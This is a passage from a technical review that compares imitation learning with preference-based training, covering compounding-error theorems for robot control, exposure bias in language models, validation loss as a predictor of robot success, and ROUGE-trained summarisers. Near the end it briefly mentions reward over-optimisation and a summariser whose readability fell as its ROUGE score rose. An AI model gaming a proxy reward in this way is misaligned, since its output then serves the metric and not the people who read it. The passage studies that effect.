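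This weakens one argument for collecting preferences, since the method learns a rule for judging whole answers from demonstrations alone. But the method is still designed to do nearly as well as the demonstrator. The theorems on closeness are more restrictive because they limit improvement as well as loss. If a policy's average quality must be within 0.058 of the demonstrator's, it cannot be more than 0.058 better. Removing the horizon from the bound therefore does not correct for careless demonstrations. No bound on distance to the demonstrator could have guaranteed the result that Stiennon and colleagues found, where raters preferred a trained model's summaries to the human references.

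## Mathematical results for continuous robot actions

The horizon-independent guarantee for log loss requires the policy's distribution over whole runs to be close to the demonstrator's. This is achievable in text because a policy can write exactly the token the demonstrator wrote. But a robot's action consists of real numbers, so a policy that steers 0.501 where the demonstrator steered 0.5 has taken a different action. If both are deterministic, the squared Hellinger distance between them is 2, the maximum, and it would be the same if the policy had steered −1.

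*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that more demonstrations do not close this gap. A learner given $n$ exact examples of how a demonstrator responds to a single measurement can get within about $1/n$ of the right action, but in the worst case it never matches the action exactly. The older bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ does not help either, because $\varepsilon$ measures how often the policy disagrees with the demonstrator, and here they disagree at every step, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.

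A steering error of 0.001 rarely matters in itself, so it makes more sense to measure how far an action is from the demonstrated one than to check whether they match exactly. But the action that minimizes the distance to two good actions can itself be bad, and physics can amplify a small error into a large one.

### Averaging two good routes

Suppose that demonstrators pass an obstacle at −1 or +1 equally often, and that a policy outputs a single number and learns by squared error. Driving straight into the obstacle, at 0, has a lower expected loss than committing to the right-hand side:

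$$\text{straight on: } \tfrac12(0+1)^2+\tfrac12(0-1)^2 = 1, \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac12(1+1)^2+\tfrac12(1-1)^2 = 2$$

Choosing a side by coin toss, exactly as the demonstrators do, also scores 2. The best single answer under squared error is always the average of the demonstrated actions, even if no one would want to carry it out.

Log loss over bins does not have this problem. A policy that gives each side a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2$, while one that puts all its probability on the middle bin has an infinite loss. Flow matching also avoids the problem, although it uses squared error, because it applies the error to the direction for moving a noisy action. Some starting noise then ends up at −1 and some at +1.

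Averaging also blurs sudden changes of plan. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) compared squared-error policies with energy-based ones, which score candidate actions and choose the best. In an artificial task, a particle had to reach one place and then switch abruptly to another. With 2,000 demonstrations, energy-based policies succeeded 95% of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while squared-error policies reached that rate in only up to 8. When a simulated arm had to push a block to two targets in turn, energy-based policies succeeded 99.0% of the time and squared-error policies 89.7%.

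However, a policy that can represent several routes may still perform poorly. Florence and colleagues also tested mixture density networks, which have this ability, but they succeeded at pushing the block from camera images only 10% of the time, against 87% for squared error. The obstacle example may also be less typical than it looks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that the diffusion policies they trained, which generate actions by removing noise in steps, seldom split their probability between clearly different actions.

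### Errors that grow by a percentage

Suppose a gripper is 1 mm off course and the error grows by 10% a step. After 50 steps the error is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ times larger, so the gripper is nearly 12 cm off course. If the policy also adds a new error of 1 mm at every step, the total error is about 1.28 m. If errors shrink by 10% a step instead, the original millimetre nearly disappears, and the new errors never add up to more than 1 cm.

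*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) bounds how far the policy's run can deviate from the expert's after time $t$. The bound is the policy's error in the expert's own situations multiplied by $\frac{L_a}{\beta}(e^{\beta t}-1)$, where $L_a$ and $\beta$ are constants of the system. The paper proposes training on how fast the actions change as well as on the actions themselves, which reduces the policy's error but does not change the exponential factor.

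### Two systems with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues asked whether exponential growth can occur even in systems that a control engineer would consider easy. In their setting, the state $x_t$ and action $u_t$ fully determine the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. The state also determines the expert's action, which changes gradually as the state changes. The learner gets $n$ complete demonstrations. It does not know $f$, and it cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more demonstrations.

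They also require the system to be *stable*, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially. For two runs with different starting states and actions, the gap between them must satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. This has to hold both for the system by itself and for the system with the expert steering it. Nothing guarantees that it holds when a learned policy does the steering.

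Their proof rests on a pair of systems, which are easier to follow with numbers filled in. The state has two parts, a drift $s$ and a position $p$, and the expert controls them through $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{System A:}\quad s' = 1.4s + 0.6p + u, \qquad p' = -0.6s + 0.2p + v$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad s' = -0.9s + 0.6p + u, \qquad p' = 0.2p + v$$

Without any action, both systems settle at zero. In system B, the drift changes sign and shrinks by 10% at each step. In system A, the drift would grow by 40% per step on its own, but it pushes $p$ in the opposite direction, and $p$ then pulls the drift back.

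The expert for system A chooses $u = -1.4s - 0.6p$ and $v = 0.6s$. The expert for system B chooses $u = 0.9s - 0.6p$ and $v = 0$. Each expert removes any drift in one step and shrinks $p$ to a fifth of its size.

Now let every demonstration start with no drift. The drift stays at zero, the only action anyone sees is $u = -0.6p$, and demonstrations from the two systems are identical. A smooth policy that copies them has to behave roughly like $u = as - 0.6p$ near zero, where the demonstrations give no clue to the value of $a$. Copying the $-0.6p$ also cancels the pull of $p$ on the drift, which was what kept system A stable. Each step then multiplies the drift by $1.4 + a$ in system A or by $-0.9 + a$ in system B:

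| Policy's response to drift, $a$ | Multiplier in system A | Multiplier in system B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (as expert A) | 0 | −2.3 |
| 0.9 (as expert B) | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0 (no response) | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | −1.15 |

The two multipliers always differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. Even at that minimum, a drift grows to about 1,080 times its original size in 50 steps.

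To cause the first drift, the full construction starts half the runs in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The learner's error there becomes a drift at the next step. With $n$ demonstrations, this error is about $\varepsilon_n = n^{-r/k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to the curve and $r$ measures how smooth it is.

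Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a suitable learner can keep its error on the expert's own runs down to the order of $\varepsilon_n$. But for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, there is a system in the family on which the error in execution is at least

$$c \cdot \min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

A simple policy acts on the current state alone, and its average action varies smoothly with that state. $L$ limits how steeply the average action changes, and $M$ limits how sharply it bends. The policy may add noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, extending a task by 100 steps multiplies $1.05^T$ by about 131, and offsetting that increase takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

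This result depends on the learner not having access to the physics, $f$. If it had access to $f$, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable, and its error in execution would then be at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, for any horizon.

The result is worse for systems that stay stable only because the expert steers them, such as a broom balanced on one hand. The error can then double at every step until it reaches a fixed limit, so an initial error of 0.001 can reach that limit in about ten steps. No learning algorithm or type of policy avoids this if it learns only from expert runs. But the proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 37 for a run of 50 steps.

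### Chunks, randomness and disturbed demonstrations

Because the result is restricted to simple policies, other kinds of policy may avoid the problem. Suppose the system is $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1x_t + u_t$, in one dimension, and the learner does not know the sign. Any fixed smooth response makes a small error grow under one sign or the other. Alternating between $u = -1.1x$ and $u = 1.1x$ works under both signs, because one of the two actions cancels the error exactly. Choosing between them at random with equal probability at each step also works for most runs. After ten steps only one run in 1,024 still has an error, though that error is by then very large.

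Diffusion policies can represent this kind of state-dependent randomness, so the theorem about simple policies does not cover them, but training may not find such a strategy. For a broad class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound. The error still grows exponentially, but only up to a threshold that falls with more data, though more slowly than $\varepsilon_n$ does.

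They also simulated a version of their hard but stable system and measured the largest drift in each run. Ordinary imitation with squared error did badly, and its drift in execution rose during training even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and improved further with *action chunks*, in which the policy predicted four or eight actions together and carried them out before taking a new observation. Random actions produced more drift than the learned policies at first but less in the end, because the system is stable if left alone. The simulation confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is, because the system was built to be hard.

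Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved the observation about chunks for systems that are stable by themselves. The policy cannot react to a drift while a chunk is running, so the system's own stability shrinks the drift. Suppose the drift shrinks by 10% a step, and the policy triples what is left each time it reacts. If the policy reacts at every step, the drift becomes 2.7 times larger each step. With chunks of 11 steps, the factor per chunk is $3 \times 0.9^{11} = 0.94$, so the drift dies out.

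With long enough chunks of actions, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. But the policy must execute the whole chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first gives no protection against compounding errors. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in a hypothetical version of the system, and how to enforce this in training is still an open question.

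Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot arm is stable in the required sense when the policy commands a position for the hand and a fast low-level controller moves it there. On Tool Hang, a high-precision simulated task, they trained policies on 100 runs by an expert that saw the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased success, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

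For systems that need the expert's steering, the method changes the demonstrations instead. In some runs, random noise disturbs the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but the dataset records the actions the expert intended. The other runs, which make up half the total in the main theorem, have no added noise. In the example with two systems, the noise would cause some drift, and the data would then include the expert's response to it, $-1.4s$ or $0.9s$.

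For smooth systems, adding noise to the expert's actions reduces the growth of the bound from exponential to linear in $T$. Simchowitz and colleagues have a similar result for demonstrations that already spread out smoothly in every direction, whereas the added noise only needs to reach the directions in which errors grow. On HalfCheetah, adding noise did about as well as DAgger without running the learned policy during data collection. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the ones the expert intended was catastrophic.

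### Turning actions into tokens

OpenVLA converts each movement to tokens, which a policy can match exactly. However, each token stands for a range of values, and the robot carries out one representative value from that range instead of the demonstrated action. The guarantees for text therefore don't carry over, because this rounding error affects the robot's motion at every step, however many demonstrations there are.

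Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out when this does little harm. They assume a stable system and a policy whose action probabilities change gradually with the state. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the loss compared with the expert is, leaving out constants, at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + T^2\varepsilon_q$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the rounding error. With OpenVLA's 256 bins, rounding moves each number by at most 1/512 of its range if the robot uses the middle of the bin. Over 60 steps the second term is then about 7 points out of 60. Cao and Xie also prove that a loss proportional to $T\varepsilon_q$ is sometimes unavoidable, which would be about 0.1 points here. That leaves a wide gap between the two bounds, but neither is exponential.

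Equal bins are safer than tokens a network learns to assign. Even if a learned scheme has a small average rounding error on the demonstrations, it can assign very different tokens to two nearly equal actions in some rare state. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which this reduces the reward by a constant share at every step, even with unlimited data.

### Evidence from simulated tasks

The practical success of action chunks is weak evidence that exponential error is the usual problem. For systems that need not be stable, Lazzati and colleagues prove worst-case error growth over $T$ steps of $2^T$ for single actions and $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for chunks of $k$ actions. Over 60 steps, that is about $10^{18}$ for single actions and 9,261 for chunks of 20. If each action specifies a target position and the robot goes almost straight there, the growth is only quadratic, even for single actions.

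The same bound of $(k+1)^{T/k}$ applies to a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the robot saw $k$ steps earlier. The benefit therefore comes from the older observation, which contains less accumulated error, and does not require making fewer decisions. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, single actions succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunks 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%.

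On Tool Hang, the delayed policy had a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 75.2% for the chunked policy. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect like averaging several models, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays. Choosing a delay at random for each step raised the success rate to 71.8%.

Chunks also help a robot imitate human demonstrators who pause. A policy that sees only the last frame or two cannot tell how long it has been waiting, so it may hover indefinitely. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) consider this the main reason for using chunks. When they replaced the human demonstrators with scripted ones that acted only on recent frames, policies on all four simulated tasks did best when they took a new observation after every action.

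In Zeng and colleagues' furniture-assembly task, compounding error had a clear effect only with 100 demonstrations, where the best policy carried out four actions at a time, and a small effect with 200 or more. They suggest that the small dataset may explain why Zhang and colleagues found such a large benefit on Tool Hang. Zeng and colleagues also found that policies with a longer memory and 1,000 demonstrations reached 93.2% while looking again after at most three actions. The best policy with a short memory needed chunks of six actions and reached 90.6%.

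*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured error growth directly in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed one action, replayed the rest unchanged and tracked the gap for 24 steps. In states from the demonstrations, the median growth rate was between 0.7% and 2.6% a step, depending on the task. If the rate stayed constant, an error would grow to 1.4 to 3.7 times its original size after 50 steps, far less than 117 times. Growth also tended to level off after the first few steps.

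Errors grew much faster in some states than in the median state. On Tool Hang, they grew by at least 12% a step in one state out of twenty. Errors shrank by at least half over the 24 steps in no more than 5.5% of demonstration states in any task. These tasks therefore don't usually show the explosive growth in the lower bounds or the steady shrinkage that the guarantee for chunks assumes. Giving the policy a new observation at every step rarely turned a growing error into a shrinking one.

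### What this implies for preferences

The lower bounds apply to every method that learns only from expert runs, including offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the runs' recorded rewards, and even a learner that knows exactly how the task will be scored. In the construction for stable systems, every expert run has a cost of zero, so a rater comparing two of them could only rate them equal, and collecting such preferences would add no information.

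Runs that go wrong are more informative. Suppose two policies, one with $a = -1.4$ and the other with $a = 0.9$, are each run once from a small initial drift. In system A, the drift disappears under the first policy and more than doubles at every step under the second. In system B, the reverse happens. A rater can therefore identify the right response from a single comparison, without knowing anything about the physics. But anyone who fitted a model to the recorded states could learn the same thing without a rater, so the essential part is the off-course data.

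None of these theorems shows that preference-based training would succeed in general. Simchowitz and colleagues list learning from suboptimal data and the value of fresh interaction as open questions. A real robot may have many unknown responses, and each comparison provides at most one bit of information about all of them combined. A fixed set of failures also covers only the mistakes of the policies that produced it, and training may move the new policy toward behavior that the set doesn't cover.

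Imitation can also use data collected off course. When an expert corrects a disturbed robot, the dataset includes the right action at each step, whereas a comparison records only which run went better. There is also a proof that noise injection avoids exponential error growth in smooth systems, and none of these papers proves the same for preferences. The theoretical case for preferences is therefore strongest where nobody can demonstrate the recovery but people can still recognise a better run.

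## Measurements of whether per-step loss tracks quality

The theorems bound how far errors can spread, but they do not establish how far errors actually spread in trained models or whether a lower loss on held-out demonstrations means better sequences. Researchers have studied both questions by testing trained policies, the first mostly in language and the second mostly in robotics.

Language researchers usually report per-step loss as *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss per token on text the model has not seen. A perplexity of 28 corresponds to an average loss of 3.3, equal to the loss from guessing among 28 equally likely tokens at each step.

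### The dispute over exposure bias

By 2019, researchers had proposed more than a dozen training methods to fix exposure bias, but hardly anyone had measured how much harm it did. He, Zhang and colleagues measured it in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) by varying the text that a model had to continue. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia the first 20 tokens of an article and then a prefix of 20 to 60 more, taken either from the real article or from the model's own writing. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. If its earlier mistakes made its later writing worse, it should have written better after the real text, and the gap should have widened as the prefix got longer.

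The gap between text written after real tokens and text written after the model's own was around 1% on automatic scores and did not widen. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave an average of 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own. Ratings of how well the new text fitted the earlier text differed by 3% to 4% at every length, but some of that difference is unavoidable because it is hard to fit well with a poor prefix. The automatic scores could detect damage, since scrambling the words of the real prefix lowered one of them, which counts matching runs of words, by 6% to 10%. This damage faded as the model kept writing.

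He and colleagues also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained to produce text that a second network can't tell from real text, and never trained on real prefixes. It mostly predicted the next word better after its own text than after real text, as one would hope of a model without exposure bias, but its text was still worse overall than an imitation-trained model's. Removing exposure bias is therefore not enough to produce good text; even a model that ignored the context completely would have none.

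Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion, using a measure based on Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound. The smallest GPT-2 model continued Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens, and a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia served as the ideal writer. At each position they compared the log probabilities the two models gave to the ideal writer's next token. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average gap when a human wrote the text so far, and $R(l)$ the total gap over $l$ tokens when the policy wrote it. Without accumulation, $R(l)$ would equal $l\varepsilon$, so the share of extra error is

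$$\text{excess}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon}$$

This excess grew roughly linearly with length, so total error grew almost quadratically. The excess was 39% when the model sampled normally, 61% when it always took the most likely token, and 25% when it sampled more randomly than usual. Perplexity cannot reflect these differences because it depends only on the model's predictions for human text, and the model was the same each time.

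That is better evidence against perplexity as a measure of quality than the correlations Arora and colleagues report between perplexity and per-step error (0.9997) and between perplexity and accumulated error per token (0.40). The first correlation is high nearly by definition. Both also appear to compare different lengths of text from one model, so they don't show whether models with lower perplexity write better.

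The two findings are closer than they first appear. At 512 tokens, the quadratic bound would allow an excess of 51,100%, far above 25% to 70%. Text length also matters. If ordinary sampling gives 39% at 512 tokens and the excess grows linearly, the total error after 60 tokens is only about 5% above the minimum, and the error on the sixtieth token alone is about 9% above it. He and colleagues found 1% to 3% when they compared next-word predictions directly, with similar results at 100 tokens, so length does not explain the whole difference.

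The rest of the difference may come from the metrics. He et al. used distances between word distributions with a fixed maximum, while Arora et al. used log ratios, which have no maximum. Suppose one passage in a hundred has fallen into a loop, and in that passage the policy gives the obviously correct next word a probability of 0.0001. This adds 0.09 to the average log ratio, but at most 0.01 to an average distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

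The GPT-2 model that Arora and colleagues use as their ideal writer also scores strange text unreliably, because it was trained on human writing. They measured quality mainly by repetition and vocabulary variety. Their example from the setting with the lowest excess isn't repetitive, but it describes General Grant's arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applied their measure to models that learn from larger ones to handle images and text, and still found exposure bias. But for summaries of the length Stiennon and colleagues used, both measurements suggest the effect is small. At 48 tokens, the straight-line estimate gives an excess of about 4% for ordinary sampling. Exposure bias is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people preferred the preference-trained summaries, unless mistakes do much more harm when summarising than when continuing a Wikipedia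 article.

### Long tasks and a model's own mistakes

Language models now write far longer sequences than GPT-2 did. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that if each token is wrong with probability $e$, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct is $(1-e)^n$, which falls as the answer gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that token errors are not independent, because a model can look back at everything it has written, and that error rates sometimes fall later in a sequence.

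Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this on a task with trivial steps. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. If accuracy per step is a constant $p$ and nothing corrects mistakes, a model has an even chance of getting through $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps without an error, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Per-step measures can therefore make large differences in the quality of whole sequences look small, even when one error does not make later errors more likely.

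However, accuracy fell after the first turn. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant per-turn accuracy would have to be below 95.5% to produce that result.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained many errors. Exposure bias predicts a similar effect, which here appears at the level of whole answers.

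"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But these models also discard their earlier reasoning and don't refer back to their old answers. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, so the experiment does not show that the training method made the difference. The best thinking model of the time, GPT-5, could carry out 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

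Mistakes can also persist without causing new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on processing 400 records and numbering each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to a single number in the model's history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and was still off by exactly 10 after 16 to 20 steps. Line-by-line scoring would count every later number as an error, although the model performed every later addition correctly. Adding an accurate reminder before each message corrected the count within two steps.

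Larger models are also vulnerable to errors in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten models, including frontier ones, and found that wrong answers in the context led to mistakes on problems the models could otherwise solve. The wrong answers were random, so the effect may be stronger or weaker with a model's own errors. But language-model agents often notice and repair their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Neither the theory of steady decay nor the idea that models simply recover fits all of these results.

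The loss can even fall as a sequence gets worse, because a model adapts to bad text and can then predict it easily. *When Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026) found this in music models. Inserting noise into a piece raised the loss briefly, and then the model adapted. Absolute loss also did not reliably separate classical masterpieces from generic pieces in the training set.

### Choosing a robot policy by its loss

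Robot researchers save copies of a policy, called *checkpoints*, during training and have to decide which one to use. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), often called the robomimic study, found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, the *validation loss*, can give a policy that almost always fails. On a simulated task called Square, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time and the one with the lowest validation loss 2.7%. On a task called Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The validation loss reached its minimum early in training, while success kept improving long afterwards. Using more demonstrations for validation did not help.

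*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) examines this question on a real robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball, rather than either of two red ones, and drop it in a basket. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations. Cowling held out 25 and trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes the training and robot trials in detail.

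Cowling tested four kinds of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained on the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models that had already been trained on other robot data. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations with the idle seconds at the start trimmed off. Cowling ran 930 rollouts across 82 checkpoints, with ten rollouts for most checkpoints.

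The four kinds of policy minimise different losses, so Cowling compared them by *held-out error*, the average distance between the actions a policy outputs and the demonstrated ones, over the steps the robot would carry out before looking again. More demonstrations reduced this error and made every kind of policy more successful. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100.

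Held-out error and success therefore had the expected negative correlation within each kind of policy. Cowling used rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). But simulations in which success depended only on the number of demonstrations gave almost the same values:

| Policy | Error against success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among models with the same demonstrations |
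|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

None of the correlations in the last column differs reliably from zero. Once the number of training demonstrations was known, held-out error did not help predict a model's success. This is partly due to noise. With ten rollouts, a model's success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and models with the same training data often differed in held-out error by only a few per cent, so a weak connection could easily go unnoticed.

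Across the different kinds of policy trained on 200 demonstrations, those with higher held-out error generally succeeded more often (rank correlation +0.90). The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The ranking has only five entries, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least this high about one time in 24. The comparison is also unfair to ACT, because errors grow as predictions reach further ahead, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24.

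### Arms that never move

Most of this resulted from the arm never leaving its resting position, which happened in 96% of rollouts with the untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% of those with SmolVLA. With ACT and π0.5, the arm always started moving.

Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the human operator always started moving eventually. Each recording began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, during which the correct action was to hold still. A policy that would hold still forever scores well on those frames. Trimming the pauses raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, while its held-out error got slightly worse. The two versions used different validation frames, so their errors are not strictly comparable, but the errors gave no indication of a tenfold improvement in success.

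SmolVLA and π0.5 are the fairest to compare because both carry out 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%, which agrees with their nearly equal errors. The four SmolVLA models trained on all 200 demonstrations moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of 10 rollouts, although their errors differed by only about 1%.

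Across all SmolVLA models, held-out error had a correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success once it was moving. So the error does help predict how well a policy handles the part of the task that demonstrations cover. But the −0.81 comes from models trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data may again explain much of it.

For some policies, the training loss is a worse guide to quality than the error in the actions. Diffusion Policy learns to remove noise added to demonstrated actions, and its loss measures how well it does this at every noise level. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose during training to between 2.8 and 5.3 times its first recorded value. Meanwhile, the error in the actions the policy produced stayed level or fell, by up to 29% for the untrimmed version. SmolVLA, which uses flow matching, showed the same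 pattern. Cowling's explanation is that these networks partly memorise the training actions, so they get worse at removing noise from unfamiliar actions, but the full denoising process ends at a familiar action that suits the situation better as training continues. Stopping when the held-out loss was lowest would have ended each of these runs after a tenth of the planned training.

All these results come from one task, one arm and one operator. The trials also took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. In brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light, so the dim light partly caused the failure to start.

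### Which differences the error can detect

Results from other robots range from no correlation to an almost perfect one. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 281 policies in about 1,700 trials in which a five-fingered hand had to grasp a network cable and plug it in. Across 21 versions of one policy, validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success at plugging in. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the lowest loss reached during training, while the robot ran the final checkpoint, from much later in training. Of 67 measures they calculated without running the robot, only five tracked success at plugging in, and only within that one kind of policy. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted motion was. No measure tracked success at grasping.

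At the other extreme, *WorldToken* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.98 between held-out action error and success for 50 policies in a simulator. In all ten comparisons between a small and a large model trained on the same data, the model with lower error also had higher success. But the paper warns that small differences in error are a weak basis for ranking policies.

In one simulated benchmark, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, found that how well squared action error tracked quality depended on how the checkpoints differed. The error ranked them perfectly when they differed only in length of training, but almost in reverse when they differed only in the amount of training data, where the correlation between error and quality was +0.90. Over all 27 checkpoints, the correlation was −0.61.

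They then had an AI agent watch the demonstration videos and mark the moments that decide the outcome, such as closing the gripper on a bottle. Counting errors only at those moments strengthened the correlation to −0.78, and further adjustments for timing and for how the robot combines its predictions brought it to −0.87. This supports the complaint that per-step loss treats harmless and serious mistakes alike. The harmless ones can dominate the total, since carrying a bottle takes many more frames than grasping it.

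The improved measure also did better in most of Huang and colleagues' comparisons on real robots, but each comparison ranked only four policies. The results were less consistent when different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, because a policy then gets a worse score for not matching the style of the validation demonstrations.

More accurate action predictions do not guarantee stable behaviour. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an improved version of OpenVLA predicted individual actions more accurately than the original, but on a real robot arm both drifted off course or stalled.

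### A poor yardstick can be a good objective

A loss can work well for training a policy even if it is a poor guide for choosing between trained ones. Training only requires the loss to push the policy in a useful direction, while choosing often requires detecting a difference of a few per cent between policies that have all learned most of what the demonstrations contain. ACT reached 37 successes in 40 through ordinary imitation training, although its loss did not predict which of several similar ACT models would do best.

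Preference-based training can also fail, since a reward model that ranks ordinary summaries well can still lead to reward over-optimisation. The failures of validation loss therefore do not by themselves show that preference-based training would do better. But because of those failures, the two methods need to be compared by judging complete summaries or robot runs, since a preference-trained policy could have a higher loss on demonstrations and still be the better one.

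Cowling fixed most of the motionless-arm problem by cutting a few seconds from each recording, without changing the loss. Preferences might also have fixed it, since a person comparing two runs would have spotted the fault immediately, but collecting them would have required rollouts on the robot, while trimming needed only the existing recordings.

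## Human evaluations of trained summarisers

People can read two finished summaries of the same text and say which is better, so summarisation was an early test of preference-based training against imitation. Raters preferred the preference-trained summaries by wide margins. It is less clear how much of the margin came from the training method, because the raters' own habits could have influenced their choices and the imitation-trained models learned from demonstrations that were often poor.

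### Training on word overlap

Early attempts to train on whole summaries used an automatic score, ROUGE, instead of people. ROUGE compares a summary with a human-written one, called the *reference*. In the simplest version, which Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization*, sets out along with its variants, one counts the words that the two have in common. Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall $R$, dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision $P$, and the usual score combines them:

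$$\text{ROUGE}_{F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference summary is "My sister Maria is angry that I missed her wedding", a summary that replaces "angry" with "mad" shares nine of its ten words and gets a ROUGE score of 0.90. Replacing "Maria" with "Laura" also gives 0.90, while "Maria is furious because I skipped her wedding", which is correct, scores 0.56. ROUGE scores the whole output, but like log loss, it doesn't distinguish a synonym from a wrong name.

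Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on 287,113 news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, using the bullet points that accompany each story as its reference. For every story the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the likeliest word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE score, training made it more probable, and otherwise less. Five people then rated the summaries of 100 stories from 1 to 10:

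| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

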